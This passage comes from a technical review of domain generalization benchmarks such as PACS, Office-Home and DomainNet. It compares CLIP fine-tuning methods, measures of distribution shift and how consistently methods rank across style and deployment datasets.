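| Probing, then fine-tuning | 90.3 / 78.6 / 88.4 | 78.5 / 43.4 / 75.5 | 64.4 / 22.7 / 51.3 |
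| SWAD | 94.6 / 79.1 / 92.4 | 84.8 / 49.9 / 81.8 | 72.3 / 28.6 / 57.9 |
| MPA | 95.4 / 82.7 / 94.3 | 85.1 / 51.0 / 82.0 | 73.6 / 29.6 / 58.9 |
| Attention tuning | 96.4 / 84.2 / 95.4 | 84.8 / 51.4 / 81.9 | 69.2 / 26.8 / 55.4 |
| MIRO | 97.6 / 84.7 / 96.4 | 88.8 / 56.6 / 85.8 | 72.4 / 28.4 / 57.5 |
| VL2V-SD | 98.0 / 85.0 / 96.9 | 91.4 / 56.6 / 88.3 | 78.1 / 31.8 / 62.0 |
| CLIPood | 97.7 / 87.2 / 96.8 | 90.9 / 63.9 / 88.3 | 78.9 / 33.9 / 63.6 |
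| MIRO with SWAD | 97.6 / 85.4 / 96.6 | 90.5 / 59.0 / 87.6 | 77.0 / 32.0 / 61.4 |
| MIRO with MPA | 98.1 / 87.8 / 97.2 | 90.7 / 60.0 / 87.9 | 78.2 / 33.1 / 62.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the test domain too | 97.8 / 92.9 / 97.2 | 88.5 / 61.9 / 86.2 | 81.6 / 48.8 / 70.4 |

SAGM looks for flat minima, as SWAD does. MPA averages a network's weights over training, like SWAD, but always starts averaging after 600 steps. Attention tuning updates only one type of layer. VL2V-SD trains the network to reproduce a blend of CLIP's image and text outputs. CLIPood keeps the network's weights and outputs close to CLIP's.

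On PACS with no images removed, OpenCLIP got 97.0% zero-shot. Fine-tuning it on three styles with ERM lowered accuracy by about 12 points, to 85.2%. The best of twelve methods, MIRO with MPA, got 97.2%, only 0.2 points above zero-shot. ERM does no better with OpenCLIP than with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet (85.5%), so plain fine-tuning removed the advantage of web pretraining.

The size of that loss depends on the set-up. Cheng and colleagues list ERM at 93.7% on PACS with a CLIP network of the same size, against 96.2% zero-shot. This network and the previous one were trained on different web collections, and the fine-tuning settings may also have differed. In both cases, ERM does worse than no fine-tuning.

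### What the poorly matched images are

The alignment score doesn't distinguish between causes of a poor match, as Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge, so an "out-of-pretraining" image isn't necessarily in a style that the pretraining data lacked. Many of the poorly matched pictures seem to be hard for other reasons. Alignment was lower for small objects in all the datasets except Terra Incognita. In an automatic comparison of the two parts, the poorly matched "giraffes" among the PACS paintings often showed deer, and the "horses" often bulls. Most of the poorly matched images in PACS are of people, and in Office-Home they are mainly markers and toys.

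Some of the out-of-pretraining images probably have wrong labels. Teterwak and colleagues checked samples of 100 images at each level of alignment. In the samples with alignment between 0.15 and 0.20, all of them out-of-pretraining, 12% of the Office-Home labels and 11% of the DomainNet labels were wrong, but none of the PACS labels were. This may be one reason why even a network fine-tuned on the test domain got only 48.8% on the out-of-pretraining part of DomainNet.

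Another check used DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. With MIRO and MPA, it got 97.1% on the well-matched part of PACS and 85.0% on the other, even though the split came from OpenCLIP's alignment scores. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the similarity between the two models to both having learned from large web collections. The models could also have similar results if the images in the second part are harder for any model.

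They conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the network learned in pretraining and fail to learn new features that carry over to other domains. Their table supports only part of this. On the poorly matched parts of the datasets, CLIPood improved on the zero-shot model by 15.8 points for Office-Home, 7.6 for DomainNet and 5.8 for PACS. On the well-matched parts, it gained 2.0 points for Office-Home and 4.0 for DomainNet, and lost 0.8 for PACS. Fine-tuning with CLIPood therefore taught the network something useful for an unseen style, especially where CLIP had been weakest, though many errors remained.

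The counts for individual PACS images show what CLIPood gained and lost compared with the zero-shot model:

| | Zero-shot model wrong, CLIPood right | Zero-shot model right, CLIPood wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-pretraining images | 70 | 179 |
| Out-of-pretraining images | 62 | 15 |

Overall, CLIPood corrected 132 images and spoiled 194, so training on three labelled styles left it with 62 fewer correct answers out of 9,686.

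### Scores in 2025 and 2026

With CLIP's mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-B/16), the best recent methods reach about 98% accuracy on PACS, 88% on Office-Home and 63% on DomainNet. Cheng and colleagues reported 97.8%, 87.1% and 62.7% in 2025. Their comparison also lists SIMPLE+, a 2023 method that matches images to suitable pretrained models, which scored higher on PACS (99.0%) and Office-Home (87.7%) but lower on DomainNet (61.9%).

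On Office-Home, *SHED* (2026) reports 87.7% for both its own method and SIMPLE+, compared with 82.4% for the zero-shot model. On PACS, differences between methods have become tiny. In *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026), the new method beat PromptStyler, an earlier method that needs no training images, by 0.1 points on average. It was 1.2 points better on paintings and 0.8 worse on sketches. At accuracies this high, chance in which pictures were included in PACS gives each average a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, so a gain of 0.1 is no evidence of a better method.

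Networks whose image encoder was pretrained only on ImageNet have more room to improve on PACS. The best one in a 2026 comparison by Kritikos and colleagues reached 92.6% accuracy, with 88.8% on sketches.

For web-pretrained models, most of the remaining room for improvement is in two DomainNet domains, infographics and quickdraw doodles. The table gives Teterwak and colleagues' results on the whole dataset, broken down by domain.

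| Method | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Real | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.9 | 49.6 | 68.7 | 12.7 | 85.7 | 66.0 |
| ERM | 73.1 | 27.4 | 55.7 | 19.0 | 68.5 | 59.3 |
| MPA | 78.3 | 37.9 | 67.4 | 25.2 | 76.5 | 68.2 |
| MIRO with MPA | 80.7 | 47.2 | 70.4 | 23.9 | 81.4 | 70.6 |
| CLIPood | 78.4 | 52.9 | 72.6 | 21.2 | 85.9 | 70.7 |

Doodles and infographics account for 58% of CLIPood's average error across DomainNet's six domains. On infographics, ERM lost nearly half of the zero-shot model's accuracy, and methods that kept the network closer to CLIP did better. On doodles, ERM beat the zero-shot model. Adding MIRO, which keeps features close to the pretrained ones, lowered MPA's score on doodles by 1.3 points but raised it in the other five domains.

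The doodles are therefore the only style in the three datasets where a CLIP model clearly gains more from training on the other styles than from being kept close to its pretraining. Even so, the best methods scored only 25.2% on them. No result is listed separately for a network trained on doodles, so it is unclear how much higher scores could go.

### Used up, or a test of what fine-tuning destroys?

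PACS is no longer much of a test of generalization to new styles for models pretrained on the web. The pretraining data contain its styles, the zero-shot model is within 0.2 points of the best fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning on the test domain as well brings no improvement. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues more generally that the standard datasets have too few classes and images to evaluate models like CLIP properly.

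The same numbers can also be read, more usefully, as a measure of how much of a model's existing ability survives fine-tuning. The 12-point gap between ERM and the best method on PACS is far too large to be luck, and the methods rank in broadly the same order on all three datasets. This matters to anyone who fine-tunes a web-pretrained model. For example, a manufacturer might train CLIP to recognize its own spare parts, whose catalogue numbers appear in no web caption, and still want it to recognize them in a drawing from an old manual.

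PACS is a poor test of whether fine-tuning preserves a pretrained model's knowledge, because CLIP scores 97.0% on it without any fine-tuning. Preserving knowledge is only difficult if the model also has to learn something, and CLIP can already recognize dogs, guitars and houses. Office-Home and DomainNet leave a little more to learn, since the best fine-tuned models beat zero-shot CLIP by 2.9 points on Office-Home and 4.1 on DomainNet. Reporting how many images a method corrected and how many it got wrong after the model had them right, as Teterwak and colleagues did for PACS, would separate learning from forgetting better than the average score does.

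Training on a single style makes forgetting easier to see. When Cheng and colleagues trained CoOp, which adjusts only CLIP's text prompt, on a single PACS style, it averaged 79.9%, far below the 96.2% they report for zero-shot CLIP in their main comparison. Their single-style table lists CLIP itself at 88.7%, which is hard to explain because a zero-shot model does not use the training domain, so its average should stay the same.

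Researchers can still use these datasets to test generalization to new styles if they control the pretraining. Models pretrained on ImageNet or LAION-Natural have seen few drawings, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues promised to release their trained models and data for such experiments. But these models' scores will look bad beside those of ordinary CLIP, so a method that does best under these conditions may attract little attention.

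### Are sketches still scarce?

Li and colleagues justified PACS in 2017 by arguing that some styles have too few pictures to train on. That is no longer true of sketches in general. A developer who wants to classify sketched animals can download a model trained on millions of drawings, and OpenCLIP gets 91.6% on the PACS sketches without any training on PACS.

The argument still holds for styles that people rarely post online with a caption naming the object. Quick, Draw! has many doodles, but they come from a game's database rather than captioned web pages, which may be why CLIP does so badly on them. A style is scarce in this sense if the pretraining data contains few captioned examples of it, however many pictures exist elsewhere. CLIP might do well on the museum's paintings by one dead painter if he painted like many others, and badly if he didn't.

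When a style really is missing from the training data, the problem that Li and colleagues described remains unsolved. CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained it on photos alone. Their mixing experiments suggest that adding some drawings to the training data is easier than finding a better method for domain generalization, because a model that has seen many photos needs relatively few drawings to do well on drawings.

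## Does a change of style resemble the shifts that deployed systems meet?

Some working systems have to recognize things in a different style from their training pictures. An art historian may want to find every painting of a dog in a national collection, a shopper may draw a chair to find one like it, and a shop may want to match a customer's snapshot to its catalogue. But researchers who introduce domain generalization more often mention hospitals, roads and wildlife cameras, where the pictures remain photographs or scans but change in other ways.

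### Systems that do cross styles

Searching paintings for objects comes closest to the use Li and colleagues had in mind when they made PACS. In 2014, Crowley and Zisserman built a system that learned to recognize objects from web photos and then searched for them in a large collection of oil paintings. Labelled photos were easy to get, but few paintings had labels for the objects in them.

In sketch search, a user draws something and the system returns photos of it. The Sketchy collection, which supplied some of the photos and drawings in PACS, came out of research on this task. People looked at photos and drew the objects in them, so that a network could learn which drawings go with which photos. A system trained this way has seen thousands of sketches, so it doesn't face the shift to an unseen style that PACS tests.

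In 2015, Hadi Kiapour and colleagues published a dataset that pairs online shops' photos of clothes with street photos of people wearing them. Office-Home's Product and Real-World domains differ in a similar way, because Product images have no background. But an Office-Home classifier only has to label an image "mug", while a system that matches ordinary photos to shop photos has to find one particular mug among hundreds.

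In all three cases, the developer knows the target style in advance and usually has examples of it. The paintings to be searched are already in the collection, and a shop has its customers' pictures. Only the labels are missing, which makes these problems domain adaptation. The domain generalization rule that a method may see no target images during training suits systems that will meet conditions nobody could sample beforehand.

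### Covariate shift and concept shift

To compare a change of style with other changes, researchers split the joint distribution of images and labels into two parts, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X). Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of images, such as when a classifier trained on sunny streets is used on snowy ones. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the label that a given image should get, such as when an American dataset labels a photo of an oval ball "football" and a British one labels the same photo "rugby ball".

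*NICO++* offers a measure of each. The covariate measure compares two classifiers, h₁ and h₂. Let L_tr(h₁, h₂) be the average loss between their answers on the training images, and L_te(h₁, h₂) the same on the test images. If the loss is 1 for different answers and 0 for equal ones, L is simply how often the two disagree. The measure is the largest gap that any pair of classifiers from a chosen set H can produce:

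$$M_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\big|L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)-L_{te}(h_1,h_2)\big|$$

Suppose two classifiers give the same answer for every photo and different answers for every sketch. They disagree on 0% of the photos and 100% of the sketches, so the shift from photos to sketches is 1, the maximum. No such pair exists for two batches of photos from the same source, because whatever the classifiers do on one batch they will do on the other. If H contains every possible function, the measure equals half the total difference between the two distributions of images:

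$$M_{\mathrm{cov}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \big|p_{tr}(x)-p_{te}(x)\big|\,dx$$

For concept shift, let f_tr and f_te be the correct labelling rules in the training and test domains. The measure is how often the two rules disagree, counted on each set of images in turn:

$$M^{\max}_{\mathrm{cpt}} = \max\{L_{tr}(f_{tr},f_{te}),\,L_{te}(f_{tr},f_{te})\}$$

A second version takes the minimum of the two. If the rules disagree only about oval balls, which make up 10% of the training images and 30% of the test images, the maximum is 0.3 and the minimum is 0.1.

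Both measures appear in bounds on a classifier's test error. The upper bound is the training error plus covariate shift plus the minimum version of concept shift. The lower bound, in which ε stands for error, is

$$\varepsilon_{te}(h) \ge M^{\max}_{\mathrm{cpt}} - M_{\mathrm{cov}} - \varepsilon_{tr}(h)$$

A classifier that has learned the training domains' rule perfectly will be wrong wherever the test domains follow a different rule, and no training method can fix this. *NICO++* concludes that a good dataset for this research has a large covariate shift, which makes the task hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable.

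The true labelling rules are unknown, so the team estimated them by training one network on two randomly chosen domains and another on two others, then testing each on both sets. To measure covariate shift, they trained two ResNet-50s from random weights to agree on one set of domains and disagree on the other. On the maximum version of the measures, PACS had a covariate shift of 0.325 and a concept shift of 0.537.

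The second number is strange, because Li and colleagues built PACS so that a dog is labeled a dog in every style, and hardly anyone would relabel a picture because it is a drawing. With these estimates, the lower bound implies that the training and test errors of any classifier must add up to at least 0.537 − 0.325, or about 0.21. But the OpenCLIP model that Teterwak and colleagues tested without fine-tuning got 97.0% on PACS, so its error on two of the domains and its error on the other two add up to only about 0.06.

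At least one estimate must therefore be far from the true size of the shift. The covariate estimate is probably too low, since hardly any image could pass for both a photo and a sketch, and the integral above should be near 1. The concept estimate is probably too high, because a network trained on photos and paintings makes mistakes on sketches simply from never having seen one, and this method counts those mistakes as a different labelling rule. The estimates are still useful for comparing datasets under the same recipe, but not as absolute amounts.

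### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) divide shifts differently in *OoD-Bench*. They assume that the labelling rule never changes and that the training and test data contain the classes in the same proportions. They then look only at features that don't determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane or whether it is in flight. They call it diversity shift when some of these features appear in only the training data or only the test data, and correlation shift when some appear in both but go with different labels in each.

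Let p and q be the training and test distributions over such features z. S is the set of features that only one environment has, and T the set that both have. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Suppose 60% of the training pictures have fur texture and 40% have flat colour, while 40% of the test pictures have flat colour and 60% are bare lines. Fur occurs only in training and bare lines only in testing, so the diversity shift is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. Flat colour occurs in both sets. If half of the flat-coloured pictures show dogs and half show horses in both sets, the correlation shift is zero. If nine in ten show dogs in training and only half do in testing, the correlation shift is ½ × √(0.4 × 0.4) × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.16. The square root gives rare features little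 weight.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalization of the older term covariate shift. It attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both a feature and the label. In wildlife photos, the habitat around the camera is an obvious candidate for this variable, since it determines both the background and the animals that walk past.

To estimate the two quantities, Ye and colleagues trained a network to identify which environment a picture came from, using the picture and its label. They then compared the distributions of the network's learned features across environments. The table shows their results beside those of *NICO++*, with a dash for each missing measurement.

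| Dataset | What separates the domains | Covariate shift | Concept shift (maximum) | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style | 0.325 | 0.537 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Style and background | 0.238 | 0.505 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.302 | 0.612 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 0.256 | 0.523 | – | – |
| Terra Incognita | Camera site | – | – | 0.92 | 0.00 |
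| iWildCam | Camera site | 0.134 | 0.569 | – | – |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | – | – | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| FMoW | Time and place | 0.195 | 0.476 | – | – |
| NICO | Context, such as snow or grass | 0.276 | 0.298 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| NICO++ | Context | 0.338 | 0.192 | – | – |

iWildCam is a large collection of wildlife photos from automatic cameras. Camelyon17 consists of small pieces of tissue slides from five hospitals, and FMoW of satellite images. All three belong to WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from practical applications. Ye and colleagues rearranged NICO's photos so that animals mostly appear on grass in training and mostly on snow in testing, with vehicles the other way round, and this accounts for its correlation shift.

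By the covariate measure, iWildCam and FMoW have smaller shifts than any of the style datasets. By the diversity measure, a new camera site (Terra Incognita) or hospital (Camelyon17) is a bigger change than a new style, though both datasets are close to PACS. All three have much diversity shift and no correlation shift, while Office-Home has far less diversity shift. A researcher could argue that style changes do or do not resemble deployment shifts, depending on which half of the table they cite.

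The diversity measure doesn't distinguish features that matter for recognizing the object from features that only identify the source. If one wildlife camera printed its serial number in the corner of every picture, those digits would appear at only one site, and the diversity shift would be close to its maximum even if every animal remained equally easy to recognize. A network can identify a fixed camera nearly as well from the trees in the background, which are the same every day.

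The size of a shift on this scale is also a poor guide to difficulty. In the same study, plain training got 81.5% accuracy on PACS, where the shift was 0.81, and 63.3% on Office-Home, where it was 0.17. Office-Home has nine times as many classes, which probably matters more.

The estimates are also unreliable. Diversity shift cannot exceed 1 by definition, but the estimate for Camelyon17 was 1.07, with a standard error of 0.80. When Ye and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 with another kind of network on PACS, one estimate reached 2.68. The strangest result is for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Compared with ordinary ImageNet, it has a diversity shift of 0.06 and a correlation shift of 0.21. The same method therefore classifies the move from photos to artworks as nearly pure diversity shift in PACS but mostly correlation shift in ImageNet-R.

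ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set of photos that people can hardly tell from the original ImageNet, but networks do worse on it. Its correlation shift of 0.49 is almost as high as that of Colored MNIST, whose colours are deliberately misleading. Ye and colleagues conclude that a network can pick up shifts too subtle for a person to notice, and they recommend building datasets that capture them. A dataset like PACS, which separates its domains by visible differences, will miss these shifts.

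### Measuring style by colour

Luo, Feinglass and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Stylistic Domain Generalization with Quantitative Domain Shift Measures*, measure style alone, using nothing but the colours of the pixels. For each domain, they record how often each of the 256 brightness levels occurs in the red, green and blue channels, which gives 768 shares. They compare two such distributions, P and Q, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Li and colleagues used for PACS:

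$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KLD}(P\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KLD}(Q\,\|\,M)\big), \qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With only two brightness levels, photos that are half dark and half light (0.5 dark, 0.5 light) and sketches that are mostly white paper (0.1 dark, 0.9 light) have a divergence of about 0.15.

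Inter-domain dissimilarity is this divergence between two whole domains. Intra-class variation measures how consistent a domain is within itself. For each of its n classes, Luo and colleagues split the images into two equal halves, compute the divergence between the halves, and average over the classes:

$$\mathrm{ICV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_i,Q_i)$$

The sketches in PACS and the quickdraw doodles in DomainNet are very far from ImageNet, while the PACS photos and all four VLCS collections are close to it. Sketches and doodles also vary little within a class, whereas ImageNet's classes vary about as much as those of the photo and art domains. The domains in the style datasets range from nearly photographic to nothing like a photo, as their makers intended.

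The measure misses any change that leaves the colour shares the same, such as turning every photo upside down or shuffling its pixels into noise. Converting the photos to black and white changes the shares a great deal, though a person would still recognize everything in them. The measure would change if a hospital stained its slides a deeper pink, but it might barely change if a wildlife camera photographed animals from above instead of from the side.

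Luo and colleagues also used their measures to choose new pretraining data, 82,000 frames from Super Mario games on four generations of consoles. A network trained using these frames beat MIRO by 7.3 points on the PACS sketches and 8.1 on DomainNet's clipart. On domains that look like photographs, it matched MIRO or did slightly better. Preparing a network for large differences in style helped mostly when the test images were drawings, which most of the systems that motivate this research never receive.

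### Sketches beside camera sites, hospitals and regions

No single number measures how similar two shifts are, so the table compares what changes in the PACS sketch test with what changes in three shifts that deployed systems encounter.

| | Sketches held out of PACS | New camera site | New hospital | New region in satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Colour, texture and background vanish; outlines stay | Background, lighting and viewpoint change; fur and markings stay | Stain and scanner change; the tissue is of the same kind | Buildings and vegetation change; the view from above stays |
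| Class proportions | Change by accident of collection | Change with the habitat, and some species are absent | Can change with the patients | Change with how people use the land |
| Cue and label | Familiar cues disappear | The same background goes with different animals | A stain colour may no longer hint at disease | The same kind of roof may belong to a different kind of building |
| Domains in the data | 4 | 4 in Terra Incognita, 324 in iWildCam | 5 in Camelyon17 | 3 in FMoW, by one count |

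A change of style and a change of camera site alter an image in almost opposite ways. A sketch removes nearly everything about an animal except its shape, which is usually complete, seen from the side and centred on white paper. At a new camera site, a coyote has the same fur, but it may be half hidden, badly lit or walking out of the frame. A classifier that recognizes coyotes by their fur would fail on the sketch but might do well at the new site, while one that relies on a complete outline could do the reverse.

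Class proportions also differ between the domains in PACS, though not by design. Houses make up 17% of the photos and 2% of the sketches. In the field, the proportions carry information, because a desert camera and a riverside camera see different animals. Leave-one-domain-out accuracy on PACS treats the change as a nuisance, and the diversity measure removes it by balancing the classes before comparing domains.

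Style changes differ from deployment shifts most in how they affect the link between cue and label. A classifier that has learned to associate fur texture with dogs loses that cue in sketches, which have no fur. A wildlife classifier that has learned to associate a certain kind of clearing with deer may find a fox in such a clearing at a new site, so the cue misleads it. PACS's correlation shift of 0.00 fits this difference, since the style datasets mostly remove cues and seldom reverse them. However, the wildlife dataset Terra Incognita also scores 0.00, so either backgrounds mislead less than one would expect or the estimate misses the effect. The estimate could miss it because only features shared between sites can add to the correlation measure, and few features count as shared when a network can identify a site by its trees.

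A single domain label can cover several changes. Ye and colleagues list differences in patients, staining and image acquisition as sources of variation in Camelyon17. If a tumour detector fails at a new hospital, the label alone doesn't show which of these was responsible. Similarly, colour, texture, background and pose all change at once in the PACS sketches, so a low score doesn't show which of them mattered.

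Deployment datasets don't always have more domains. Camelyon17 has only one more than PACS, and *NICO++* counts just three in FMoW, though the images vary by both time and place. That count may refer to periods and leave out regions. iWildCam has many more, with 324 camera sites. A new site will probably resemble some of them, because people choose camera sites for similar reasons, and a researcher can estimate how much accuracy varies from site to site. If all 324 sites could serve as test domains, that variation would add only a ninth as much uncertainty to the average accuracy as it does with four. No similar estimate exists for a fifth style, because photo, painting, cartoon and sketch are not a sample from any clear population.

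Classes in iWildCam appear at 11.5 sites on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so many species occur at only a handful. *NICO++* counts this as a weakness because the standard test requires every class to appear in every domain, but wild species normally live in only some places.

### Is style too simple a way to divide the data?

*NICO++* argues that existing datasets separate their domains by "a simple criterion", such as image style, which cannot cover the complexity of real conditions. Its dataset has ten contexts shared by all 80 classes, including grass, water, winter and dim light, and ten more for each class, such as an animal's posture, the camera angle or nearby objects. The covariate shifts measured for NICO++, PACS and DomainNet were comparable (0.338, 0.325 and 0.302, all within each other's margins of error), and the paper concludes that a change of background can be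 as strong as a change of style.

A ResNet-50 with plain training averaged 77.4% accuracy on photos from contexts it had not seen, and 89.3% when its training data included photos from those contexts. The change of context lowered accuracy by about 12 points, even though all the images were photos.

The objection would count equally against datasets that aren't divided by style. An earlier version of *NICO++* also applies it to Camelyon17 and FMoW, and the later version notes that WILDS, too, divides each dataset by one attribute, such as the hospital or the camera location. But working systems do meet new hospitals and new cameras, and people usually record only one attribute. Naming a domain after one attribute is harmless if its pictures vary as they would in use. *NICO++* also built its domains largely by typing phrases like "dog sitting on grass" into search engines, much as Peng and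 colleagues searched for "aeroplane painting". Such searches find backgrounds that people bother to photograph and mention, but few blurred animals at night.

Part of the objection still holds: changes of style vary the wrong things for a system that works on photos. Separating the domains more cleanly or adding more styles would not fix this.

In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021) object instead to the test protocol. Usually, a model sees every class in every training style and nothing in the test style, and then, as they put it, "suddenly, you are exposed to sketches one day!" They point out that a child sees some things in photos and sketches and others in paintings and cartoons, but not everything in every style.

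An alternative test holds out one randomly chosen style for each class. For example, a network might train without sketches of giraffes or photos of guitars, but with sketches and photos of other classes, and then be tested on the missing combinations. PACS has seven classes and four styles, which gives 4⁷, or 16,384, such splits. Although the network has now seen all four styles, it does worse than in the ordinary test. The likely reason is that when no training sketch shows a giraffe, the network learns to treat an image being a sketch as evidence that it doesn't show a giraffe.

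Sivaprasad and colleagues' version uses the same 9,991 pictures and comes closer to the wildlife case. If a biologist's labelled photos from one camera contain no badgers, a classifier trained on them will associate that camera's background with everything except badgers. Sivaprasad and colleagues believe their version imitates the shifts in real datasets, but they ran it on style datasets, so the claim rests on analogy. It does reproduce the misleading link between cue and label that the leave-one-domain-out test mostly lacks.

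The objection that deployed systems do not suddenly start receiving sketches is right about photo systems. A hospital scanner keeps producing scans, and a developer who expects sketches can collect some. The objection is weaker for services that accept whatever people upload, because they receive drawings as well as photos. But these services receive that mixture from the first day and can sample it.

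### Does the sketch test show whether a network uses shape?

Defenders of the style datasets can accept these points and still argue that the test need not be realistic, because a large, visible change may reveal a weakness that is harder to detect with smaller changes. The suspected weakness is a reliance on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and ImageNet-trained networks pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while the networks mostly relied on texture. Training on images with randomized styles made the networks rely more on shape and made them more robust to several kinds of image damage.

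Texture may be a fragile cue, and sketches are a severe test of whether a network depends on it because they contain almost none. In experiments by Somavarapu and colleagues, randomizing the style of the training images raised accuracy on the PACS sketches.

The same experiments show that the sketch score is only loosely tied to shape, because the improved network still usually went by texture when texture and shape conflicted. When a sketch has no texture, a network can use outlines that it would ignore in a photo. A high sketch score therefore shows that a network can use shape, but not whether it does so when fur and grass are also visible. Researchers can test this directly with pictures in which the cues conflict, which takes far less computation than a full round of leave-one-domain-out training.

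Web pretraining further weakens the link between accuracy on sketches and robustness to shifts in deployment. A CLIP model can do well on sketches because it was trained on millions of captioned drawings, regardless of which features it relies on in photos.

Training on several domains doesn't guarantee that a network will learn to use shape either. Sivaprasad and colleagues made two versions of the MNIST digits, one that gave each digit its own shade of grey as a background and another that gave each its own texture. A small network trained on the grey version got 16.4% on the plain digits, and one trained on the textured version got 14.8%, where guessing would get about 10%. Training on both raised accuracy to only 24%, though the digit's shape was the only cue that worked in both.

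Whether a deployed system should rely on shape depends on its task. Shape is plausibly what a car needs to recognize a pedestrian in any clothes. For a pathologist's classifier, much of the evidence is texture, such as how the cells are packed and what their nuclei look like, and a network that ignored it would be useless. For the wildlife camera, fur pattern is a useful cue but the background is misleading. A sketch removes both, so the test penalizes a network for relying on fur as much as for relying on the background.

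Road scenes provide the best evidence that style matters to photo systems. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) studied networks that interpret driving scenes, which researchers often train on computer-generated images and then use on real ones. Restyling the training images with varied artistic styles worked better than using styles matched to the target domain, and adding new styles helped more than reusing a few. Somavarapu and colleagues had found the reverse for PACS sketches, where cartoons, the most similar source, worked best. The driving result suggests that learning to ignore style is useful on real roads even when no camera would produce the training styles.

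That supports using style for training. Using it as a test also requires that networks which do better on held-out sketches do better on held-out roads, which the driving study doesn't address. Other stress tests give reason to doubt this. Sivaprasad and colleagues cite an evaluation of 204 ImageNet models in which robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise and simulated weather, did not bring better accuracy on shifts in real data. Noise and fog are much closer to what a camera encounters than pencil drawings are.

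## Do methods that win on these datasets win on deployment shifts?

If a style dataset can stand in for a new hospital or camera site, methods should rank in roughly the same order on both, and a method that beats plain training (ERM) on held-out sketches should also beat it at the new site. The second prediction matters more to developers, who rarely compare many methods and mostly want to know whether the one in a recent paper is worth adopting.

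### PACS beside the wildlife photos

In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the same nine methods on PACS and on Terra Incognita, the wildlife photos from four camera sites. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained or lost against ERM, with settings chosen by training-domain validation. ERM got 85.7% on PACS and 47.2% on Terra Incognita.

| Method | PACS | Terra Incognita |
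|---|---|---|
| CORAL | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| MMD | −0.7 | +2.1 |
| MLDG | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| DANN | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| IRM | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Mixup | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| GroupDRO | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| C-DANN | −2.9 | +0.4 |

CORAL was the only method that beat ERM on PACS, but it came eighth out of nine on the wildlife photos. It scored 46.4% at new sites, compared with 49.3% for MMD.

However, most of these differences are too small to trust. MMD's gain of 2.1 points on Terra Incognita has a standard error of about 1.5. Yu and colleagues left Terra Incognita out of their leaderboards because its results fluctuated so much, both in their experiments and in DomainBed.

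The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the order of the nine methods on PACS and their order on each of three other datasets, under each of DomainBed's rules for choosing settings. The correlations were calculated for this report from the published averages.

| PACS compared with | Training-domain validation | Domain cross-validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
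| Office-Home | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| DomainNet | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.18 |

The correlations in the first row could support almost any conclusion. With nine methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one does, the 0.82 under oracle selection. It is that high in large part because IRM, DANN and C-DANN are the bottom three on both datasets. Among the other six methods, the correlation is about 0.4.

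Averaged over the three rules, the order of methods on PACS agrees with the order on Terra Incognita at about 0.32, on Office-Home at 0.35 and on DomainNet at 0.28. So PACS predicts the order on wildlife photos about as badly as it predicts the order on other drawings and paintings. These results are weak evidence that style datasets predict deployment rankings worse than they predict each other's. They show that the nine methods, whose scores are nearly equal, have no stable order across datasets.

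The ranking of methods on PACS differs between editions of DomainBed. Six of the nine methods also appear in the later edition that Yu and colleagues tabulate, and the correlation between the two PACS rankings of those six is 0.78. Rankings on another dataset couldn't be expected to match those on PACS much more closely than that.

### Ten methods on PACS and NICO++

Yu and colleagues' leaderboard for networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photos includes SWAD, which clearly beats ERM. The leaderboard also covers the photo dataset NICO++. Tied methods each receive the average of their ranks.

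| Method | PACS | Rank | NICO++ | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 88.1 | 1 | 80.2 | 1 | 0 |
| SagNet | 86.3 | 2 | 78.6 | 4 | 4 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 3 | 79.3 | 2 | 1 |
| ERM | 85.5 | 4.5 | 77.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Fishr | 85.5 | 4.5 | 78.4 | 5 | 0.25 |
| RSC | 85.2 | 6 | 78.1 | 6 | 0 |
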